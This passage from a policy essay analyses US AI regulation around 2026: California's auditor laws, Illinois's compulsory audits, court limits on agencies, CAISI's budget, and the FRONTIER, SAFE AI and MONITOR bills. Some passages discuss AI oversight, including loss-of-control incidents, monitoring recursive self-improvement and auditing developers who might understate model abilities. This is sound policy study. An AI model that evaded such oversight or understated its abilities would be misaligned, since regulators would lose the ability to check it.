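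The version of the bill that reached the Senate floor in January 2026 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the nonprofit Fathom as the sponsor. The final law has no commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which would also have taken over some of the duties in SB 1047.

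By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that it designates as experts in assessing risk. It must also decide how to suspend or end a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor cybersecurity and other failures. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each designated organisation must report its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

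The agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and professional practice change, so California can raise the standard for evaluators without a new statute. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but they will also help choose the criteria for the people who check their employers.

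The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), changed the original protection for certified developers. An audit that follows an approved standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Harrow could show the audit to the court, but the hospital could still win by showing that Harrow had been careless.

The law also doesn't require anybody to hire a verification organisation. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary and flexible. California has adopted the licensing part of Clark and Hadfield's plan, but has set no outcome for the verification organisations to achieve and given them no guaranteed customers. Clark and Hadfield suggested that voluntary efforts could come before government oversight. But a voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers that expect to pass, unless customers or insurers start to demand an assessment.

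The Assembly passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to the text of the law. GovBuddy's summary gives 26 August as the date it became law, which can't be right because the Assembly hadn't yet passed it. The Next Web reported two signings on Tuesday 8 September. If it meant SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, the official record dates both to 9 September instead.

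### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405 covers a wider group than SB 813. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of whether an AI system's controls meet state law requirements must first register with the Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor has to describe its services, list the standards it uses and explain any claims that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to pass an examination, so registration is not a mark of quality.

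The law has detailed rules on auditors' independence (its text and earlier versions are in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't check their own work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest. An audit firm can't assign someone to review work in which they had a significant role as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

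Legislators weakened one important rule. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bans job talks only while a person is working on the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report on Harrow on Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. California's agency could restore the 12-month wait without new legislation, because it has the power to adopt further standards of independence.

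The final law also requires auditors to describe anything they couldn't examine, including gaps in the evidence or in their access. This is one of its most useful provisions, because a clean report means little if the developer withheld important records. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as "premature", Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber argued that there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage poor audits. This is a reasonable objection to treating registration as proof of competence, but a weaker reason to have no register, because the rules on conflicts of interest and misconduct don't depend on settled technical standards. The agency estimated that a July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year,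 according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires this, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

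Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The earlier date is more reliable because *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported the signing the day it happened, with a photograph of the ceremony.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published an adequate safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures, including summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe.

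Auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read these on its premises and can limit their note-taking. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy to protect trade secrets or security. Officials would therefore struggle to tell whether the redactions hid a serious failure.

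Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that failed. Nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. The legislature could let the state assign auditors and require a second firm to recheck a sample of their findings.

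| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A group of designated expert assessors | A register of AI auditors | A yearly compliance audit |
| Must frontier developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, above $500 million in revenue |
| What happens to a bad auditor | The agency can suspend or end its designation. | The agency can remove it from the register. | The developer must find one with proven competence, but there is no state register. |
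| Main deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule requires audits that are about as strict. Developers would therefore still have to meet the state's audit requirement if Congress passed a weaker law, unless that law preempted state law.

OpenAI supported SB 315 and the independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts. But Lehane wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, because federal policymakers could set consistent rules on evaluators' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. The point about access is a good one, because an evaluator testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon may need classified information that no state can provide.

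### Who could do the work

There is no agreed count of qualified evaluators, partly because no authority has settled what qualifies one. The organisations that test frontier models for dangerous abilities include METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that are small compared with the companies they test. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that no credible system of independent audits exists yet. The EU's code of practice already makes allowance for a shortage of qualified evaluators.

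There are also few frontier developers, so the work may not need many evaluators. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a team needs six weeks to evaluate each one. Three teams could do those 120 weeks of work in a year if the releases were evenly spaced. But developers often launch within days of one another, and if four did so, three teams wouldn't be enough. A law that guaranteed evaluators regular work would give them a reason to hire before that happened.

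Established accounting firms could supply many more compliance auditors, as Google suggested in June. AB 1405 makes this easier by letting licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting. But most of these firms would need outside help to judge the quality of a test for biological risk.

The timetable will make the shortage worse. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to have outside auditors by the end of 2026. California's criteria for expert assessors may arrive a year later, and its registration requirement for auditors two years later. The first auditors will therefore set many of the profession's habits before any state agency has approved them.

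Evaluators' access matters as much as their number. They have mostly had to negotiate it with each developer, which can set conditions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it received more information than usual, including the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. Such a condition could stop even an honest evaluator from publishing a finding the developer disliked. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have much better access, but the companies could withdraw it unless a law guaranteed it.

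The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing audits. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the model is. The lowest is a limited audit over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

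Such a scale would let a legislature require more thorough audits as models become more dangerous. For example, Illinois could keep its compliance audit for most models and require a higher level of audit for any model that helps people make biological weapons. The scale would also make it harder for Harrow to present a two-day review of its paperwork as equal to a competitor's six-week examination.

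## What courts, salaries and budgets allow a US regulator to do

A federal agency that assigned evaluators to developers, or acted on the evaluators' findings, would have only the powers Congress gave it. A developer could challenge an order in court by arguing that Congress had not authorized it. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made such challenges easier, and in June 2026 it gave presidents more control over the people who run agencies.

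### Large powers need clear permission

In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of major economic and political importance must show "clear congressional authorization", a requirement lawyers call the major questions doctrine. The case concerned a rule on power plants. A section of the Clean Air Act required the EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which the EPA read as permission to move electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. It expected coal's share of production to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. The Court called the word "system", taken by itself, "an empty vessel" and ruled that it did not clearly give the EPA this power.

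In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing AI models, and conclude that no existing agency could require such licences. NIST, for example, can publish standards but can't punish a company for ignoring them. Nine months later the Commerce Department partly got around this problem with its export order against Anthropic, which restricted only foreigners' access.

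Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a 2010 Department of Energy decision that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court found the statute unclear and sided with the department. Today the court would choose whichever definition it thought fitted the statute better.

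Under the Court's opinion, Congress may still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and judges should then check only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave the definition of AI terms to agencies. Courts also still defer to agencies on questions of fact, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out. If government scientists found that Harrow's model could help plan a biological attack, and supported that finding well, a judge would be reluctant to overrule it.

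### Two clauses in court

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency and considers two clauses for its statute. The first requires the agency to "ensure AI is safe". The second lists thresholds for training compute and for scores on hacking and biology tests, and lets the agency revise them each year based on published evidence about training methods and test results.

Under the first clause, the agency orders every developer to get a licence before releasing a model. Harrow sues, arguing that Congress never mentioned licences. The agency would have a stronger case than the EPA did, because it would be relying on a new statute about AI rather than an old, seldom used section. Under *Loper Bright*, words such as "appropriate" can also give an agency room to choose. But "ensure AI is safe" doesn't specify which models the agency may regulate or whether it may stop them, so Harrow would probably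 win.

Under the second clause, the agency lowers the compute threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law now covers one of Harrow's smaller models. Harrow can hardly deny that Congress gave the agency this power. It could still argue that the agency ignored important evidence, which would make the new threshold "arbitrary" and allow a court to strike it down. An agency that published its evidence and answered objections would have a good chance of winning, so the second clause is much more likely to survive.

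A precise grant of power can also be too narrow. The Institute for Law & AI's paper warns that power to update a compute threshold may not include power to use a different measure after a technical breakthrough. US export controls once defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The government had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls hardly worked. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency replace a measure that no longer tracks the dangers named in the statute.

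Neither clause gives the agency the power to block a release, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Developers might then claim that a ban on release violates their freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would accept rules aimed at what software does rather than what it expresses. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech. If it decided that software does, a law with fixed deadlines and a quick appeal would be more likely to survive a challenge than one without them.

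### How long a rule takes

The Institute for Law & AI's paper estimates that a rule takes several months to several years to get from proposal to final text. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months.

Suppose the agency spends six months drafting a new compute threshold, and the White House takes three months to review the proposal. The public then has two months to comment, the agency takes four to respond, and the White House takes three more to review the final text. The rule takes effect a month later, 19 months after the work began. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, a threshold that was right at the start is 5.7 times too high by then. An agency required to revise its thresholds every year would have to begin each revision before finishing the last.

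Congress created most of this procedure and can shorten it. It could allow 30 days for comments, skip White House review and require a final rule within 90 days. The threshold would then be only 1.3 times too high. Mark and Scher favour exempting AI licensing from both public comment and White House review. That would be quick, but outsiders would lose the chance to point out a mistake or a favour to one company. A narrower exemption could cover only the yearly change to the listed figures and keep the full procedure for new duties.

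A regulator can also use the existing exception to the full procedure. In October 2023 the Commerce Department used it to waive the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of AI chips to China. But a court can reject an agency's reason for using the exception, so a regulator that had to use it every year would be better off with explicit permission.

### The president's power to dismiss regulators

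Congress has often tried to keep regulators independent of politics by giving them several leaders whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could dismiss her, overruling a 1935 decision that had protected commissioners.

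The majority reasoned that voters hold the president responsible for how officials enforce the law, so the president must be able to remove them. This argument is also serious when applied to an AI regulator, since an official who can hold back a major product should answer to somebody. The dissenting judges replied that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

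An AI regulator that wrote binding rules, decided cases or sued developers would be using the kind of power the Court described. If its head blocked a model made by a company the president liked, the president could dismiss her immediately. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency wouldn't have.

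A scientific panel that only published advice might still qualify for protection, because the Court did not rule it out for bodies that exercise no executive power. Protection is more doubtful for a panel that could force developers to hand over their models for testing. Developers are private parties, and the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's orders against private parties.

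The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests procedural limits that Congress could still use, such as requiring a minimum number of members or a large majority for a decision. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to relax a safety threshold, three allies of the president couldn't do it alone. The president could dismiss the other two members, but then the commission couldn't relax any threshold until somebody filled the seats. A president who wanted the commission to do nothing could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

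These limits also slow an agency down, which is dangerous when a model is about to launch. Congress could let one senior official order a short halt but require four votes to relax a rule. It could also let states or members of the public sue when the agency misses a deadline, as people did when the EPA was late with its air standards. A court order would still bind the agency after the president replaced its leaders.

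### CAISI and its British counterpart

Like the rest of NIST, CAISI can't make rules or block a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes it as working with developers "on a voluntary basis". CAISI has better access to models with weakened safeguards than most outside evaluators, but developers can withdraw that access. OpenAI asked in June for the centre to be made permanent, but Congress hasn't done so.

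For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. This was before the centre's work for the White House, so the figure is only a rough guide to what it needs or gets now. If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers.

The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year, nearly nine times the American figure. It also has access to large public computers. Like CAISI, it tests models by agreement with developers and can't order a company to do anything. More money alone would therefore make CAISI better at testing models but wouldn't make it a regulator. The European AI Office has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but few staff.

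Annual budgets create a further risk. In autumn 2025, Congress failed to agree on spending and much of the federal government closed for 43 days. OpenAI's June proposal would set a 30-day deadline for CAISI's tests. Under that rule, Harrow could have submitted a model on the first day of the shutdown and released it before the testers came back. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for licences based on outside audits, but it would also treat an audit as approved after a set time. Congress could keep the testers at work during a shutdown, or pause the deadline until they return.

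### Pay, hiring and conflicts of interest

The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Large AI laboratories often advertise base salaries above $300,000 for researchers, and add shares that may be worth more than the salary. Federal agencies can get permission to pay more for a few critical posts, normally up to $250,600 in 2025. They can also temporarily borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. In late 2023 the government's personnel office let agencies hire some AI specialists without the usual competitive ranking of candidates.

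Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank regulators set their own pay scales, and it could do the same for an AI regulator. But the UK institute attracted former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers while advertising technical posts at up to about £145,000, roughly the American pay limit. Interesting work, good computers and quick hiring seem to make up for some of the difference in pay.

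People also move between AI developers and the government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Such moves give the government expertise it could hardly get elsewhere. But an official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to anger it, even if nobody has offered her a job.

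Suppose an engineer leaves Harrow for the regulator and still owns $2 million of Harrow's shares. Federal criminal law bars her from working on matters that affect those shares. That includes Harrow's own cases and probably any rule aimed at the few frontier developers, since Harrow is one of them. She could sell the shares, and the government can let her postpone the capital gains tax, but she would normally still have to stay out of Harrow's cases for a year. That restriction would matter far more at an AI regulator, which might supervise only five companies, than at an agency that supervises thousands.

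The rules are looser when she leaves. She could never represent Harrow before the government in a case she had personally handled, but she could usually take a technical job there and advise her new colleagues in private. Congress has a stricter rule for bank supervision. A senior examiner who had continuing responsibility for examining a bank may not take a paid job there for a year after leaving. The same rule would suit an AI regulator, although it might put off some candidates because so few other employers need their skills.

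### Should the industry pay?

Developers could pay for their own supervision through fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Taxpayers would not have to pay for supervising a very rich industry, and the regulator's income could grow with its work. If Congress let the agency spend the fees without a yearly vote, a government shutdown wouldn't close it. The fees could also fund higher salaries, which Google claimed as an advantage of FARO, but a government agency would need Congress's permission to pay them.

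The strongest objection to funding a regulator through fees is that it may come to treat the companies that pay them as customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid more than a tenth of those fees. A Senate investigation found that the office had recorded serious problems at the bank for years without acting firmly. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Fees were only part of the problem, because banks could also switch to another regulator. AI developers couldn't switch if there were only one regulator, but a single developer might pay a quarter of its budget.

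Companies that pay fees to a regulator may also want something in return. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in exchange the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Approvals became faster. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is correct, the danger came from how the agency behaved under a deadline, so a fee without a promised review time would be safer.

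Congress could also set the fee by formula, so that the regulator never has to negotiate its budget with the companies. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a fee of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, ten times what Congress provided for the US institute in 2024. If the fee were based on average revenue over several years, the regulator would lose little money in the year it blocked a model.

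## The regulators proposed in Congress by December 2026

Only Congress can give a US regulator clear power to stop a dangerous model, and by 4 December 2026 its members had proposed several ways to do it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws. By contrast, the first bipartisan draft, from June, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

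### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft on 4 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to back one.

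Under the draft, large frontier developers would have to plan for a new model's risks before releasing it, follow the plan, and report serious incidents to CAISI. CAISI's standards would remain voluntary. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would give CAISI a firm legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress provided for fiscal 2024.

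The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it displaces.

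That is a fair test, and it would be hard for voluntary federal standards to pass. Steinhauser's examples, state laws on child safety and consumer protection, were weaker because the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* found that the draft largely left consumer uses of AI to the states.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

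| Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance. |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions are good enough. |

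The bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But a laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and had almost no customers wouldn't need a safety framework, because the bill requires one only from developers that meet both financial tests.

The verifiers resemble the private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed. To get a licence, a verifier must explain how it would measure risk and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. A verifier therefore has a strong reason to replace an outdated test and can do so without waiting for Congress.

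The government requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model from Harrow, the invented developer, would bring $50 billion in benefits and carry a 2 percent chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. Yet much of the benefit might go to Harrow and its customers, while people who never used the model would bear much of the loss. The bill doesn't specify whether verifiers should give the worst outcomes extra weight, so two careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

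Each developer would choose its own verifier, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. FRONTIER has better safeguards than Gujarat's old system, because the verifier must send its report to officials and the developer at the same time, and officials can order another assessment to check the findings. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. So a hospital that lost money in an attack couldn't sue a careless verifier, though it could still sue Harrow, because the bill doesn't give developers this immunity.

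### How FRONTIER would block a model

FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would have to describe any repair that would remove the danger, but the Secretary could issue it even if no repair is available.

The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in Anthropic's October draft. FRONTIER covers more causes, including chemical weapons. It also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a plain reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. A judge could find that a 1 percent chance of an attack was a present risk, even if the judge wouldn't call the attack itself imminent.

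Suppose the Secretary suspends Harrow's model on 1 March with a provisional order. Normally Harrow would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent to wait. Harrow has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order ends by 15 April unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding.

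This timetable leaves the government only five days to issue the final order if Harrow waits until 11 March and the Secretary takes the full 30 days. If officials miss the deadline, Harrow can put the model back on sale, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The provisional order would also be hard on a developer that officials had wrongly accused, because no court could review it during those 45 days except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic's draft would make Commerce persuade a judge first. FRONTIER would get a dangerous model off the market sooner, but Harrow could lose six weeks of sales because of an official mistake.

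The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule her, and both would ultimately answer to the president. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making the finding required for a final order, but only if the department has published methods for such assessments. A Secretary who never published the methods could skip the assessment. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

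A company that ignored an order in force could be fined up to $10 million a day. At the maximum, six days of fines would cancel out the $60 million that Harrow expected to gain by launching before a rival. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the June export order against Anthropic would have been unenforceable if it had cited such a risk as its basis. The government could still use export controls for another stated reason.

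### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary would have to review FRONTIER's compute threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reach that capability after two years with a ninth of the original compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. None of the bill, including the emergency orders, would then apply to the developer's model.

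The bill also tells the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, but she couldn't do this if it required lowering the threshold. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "change". Other parts of the bill are easier to update. For example, she must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, though each revision would have to go through ordinary rulemaking.

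### Trahan's revisions

As introduced, FRONTIER would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban covers fewer subjects than the June draft's freeze, but it has no end date. It would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, they might have fewer duties than California already imposes, unless a court ruled that existing obligations weren't "new". In partial return, the bill would let state attorneys general receive federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

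Trahan published a summary of a different version on 19 November. That version would displace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and have auditors examine it.

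Leaving stronger state laws in place answers Steinhauser's objection to the June draft but gives up some of the uniformity that other supporters wanted. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill for its "clear, uniform" standards. Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require a much more detailed incident report than the federal law but allow two weeks to file it instead of three days.

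Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The bill could then lose Republican votes, which it would need to override a veto.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and impose civil penalties. Officials could stop a model if it posed "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text.

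Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would require approval before anyone could release an advanced model. They see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. A statute that explicitly required licences would avoid the main legal objection to an agency creating them on its own.

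| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft, June | Introduced in July, with revisions outlined in November | Outline in November, then a discussion draft | Announced on 3 December |
| Office | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A new regulator in Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce |
| Standards and checks | CAISI writes voluntary standards. Developers carry out their own risk plans. | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements. Auditors and licensed verifiers check developers. | The regulator sets up evaluations. Outsiders check developers' work. | The regulator sets up evaluations. |
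| Release of a new model | The developer must first plan for the risks. | Legal unless officials intervene | Officials can stop a model in an emergency. | Illegal until the regulator approves |
| State law | Displaced for three years on AI development | July: displaced in three areas. November: only weaker laws displaced. | States can go further. | Stronger state laws survive. |

FRONTIER and MONITOR differ most when officials are too busy to act. Suppose Harrow finishes a model while the regulator's testers are working on four others. Harrow has to wait under MONITOR, even if the model is harmless, but can launch under FRONTIER, even if the model is dangerous.

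A House bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler falls in between. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, and could take another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. As under OpenAI's June proposal, a developer would therefore benefit from submitting its model when the testers were overloaded.

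### What happens before the rules start

FRONTIER would allow emergency orders as soon as it became law, but most of its duties would start later. Officials would have 180 days to write the first rules. The largest developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. Even if that licence came on the day the rules were finished, a developer could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire a verifier.

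Suppose most of the SAFE AI Act's duties also started 18 months after Congress passed it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times in 18 months, growing about 23-fold. If models could complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours when the law passed, they would be able to complete tasks that take about 45 hours when the duties began.

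FRONTIER's verifiers could take six more months to deliver their first reports, bringing the total to 18 months. With a doubling every three months, that would mean a 64-fold increase. But the result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. If it were seven months, the increase would be only about sixfold.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to danger. Much of the evidence comes from software tasks, which show little about whether a model can help somebody grow a virus. A task that takes a model minutes, such as finding a flaw that shuts down a hospital, may be more dangerous than a harmless week of checking a company's accounts. Danger also depends on who can use the model and how good its safeguards are. A 23-fold increase in task length therefore doesn't make models 23 times as dangerous, but it does mean the models in use when the duties start may be very different from the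 ones legislators had in mind.

An early emergency power reduces this problem, because officials could stop a model that was about to cause a catastrophe even if no other rule had taken effect yet. But they would first have to find out about the danger. FRONTIER's channel for reporting incidents could take 180 days to open, and safety frameworks could take a year to appear. Until then, officials would depend largely on voluntary tests, developers' reports on new models, whistleblowers, and the press.

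The power also doesn't cover lesser harms. If a Harrow model helped criminals steal $200 million, the Secretary couldn't use an emergency order unless there was also a risk of something much worse. An order probably wouldn't bind a third party who had already downloaded a model's published weights.

Congress could make duties that companies already perform take effect sooner. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a federal law could require them to send the same documents to the Commerce Department within 30 days. Judging whether the frameworks are good enough would take longer, because the regulator would have to hire staff first.

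### Limiting how fast models improve

A regulator could also hold developers back until oversight caught up. To limit capabilities this way, SAFE's regulator would need a measure of capability, a limit, and a rule for raising it. For example, if Harrow's best model could complete eight-hour tasks, the regulator might let Harrow train one that could complete 16-hour tasks, but nothing more capable until Harrow showed that its safeguards worked at that level. An independent evaluator would have to test the model during training, because Harrow could otherwise use tests that understated the model's abilities.

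Such a limit could stop a developer from moving several generations ahead of its own safety work. But a limit based on one general measure would treat a model that had improved mainly at accounting the same as one that had improved mainly at hacking. Separate limits for dangerous skills would be fairer, but each would need a reliable test.

A duty to keep people in charge of AI research would deal more directly with recursive self-improvement. Harrow's agents could suggest changes to the next model's training, for example, but an employee would have to approve each one. The law would need to ensure that the employee had time to understand the changes. If the agents proposed 500 a day and each took five minutes to check, the checking would take nearly 42 hours a day, or six people working full time. If only one person approved them all, most would not be properly checked.

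Trahan's revisions to FRONTIER are milder. They would use disclosure and audits to show officials how much research a company had handed to its AI systems, but wouldn't limit how much it could hand over. This would be easier to enforce than a limit, and would help officials decide whether they needed one. But oversight may get harder with time. Nat Purser of AVERI, the group that proposed levels of assurance for audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

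### Where the companies stand

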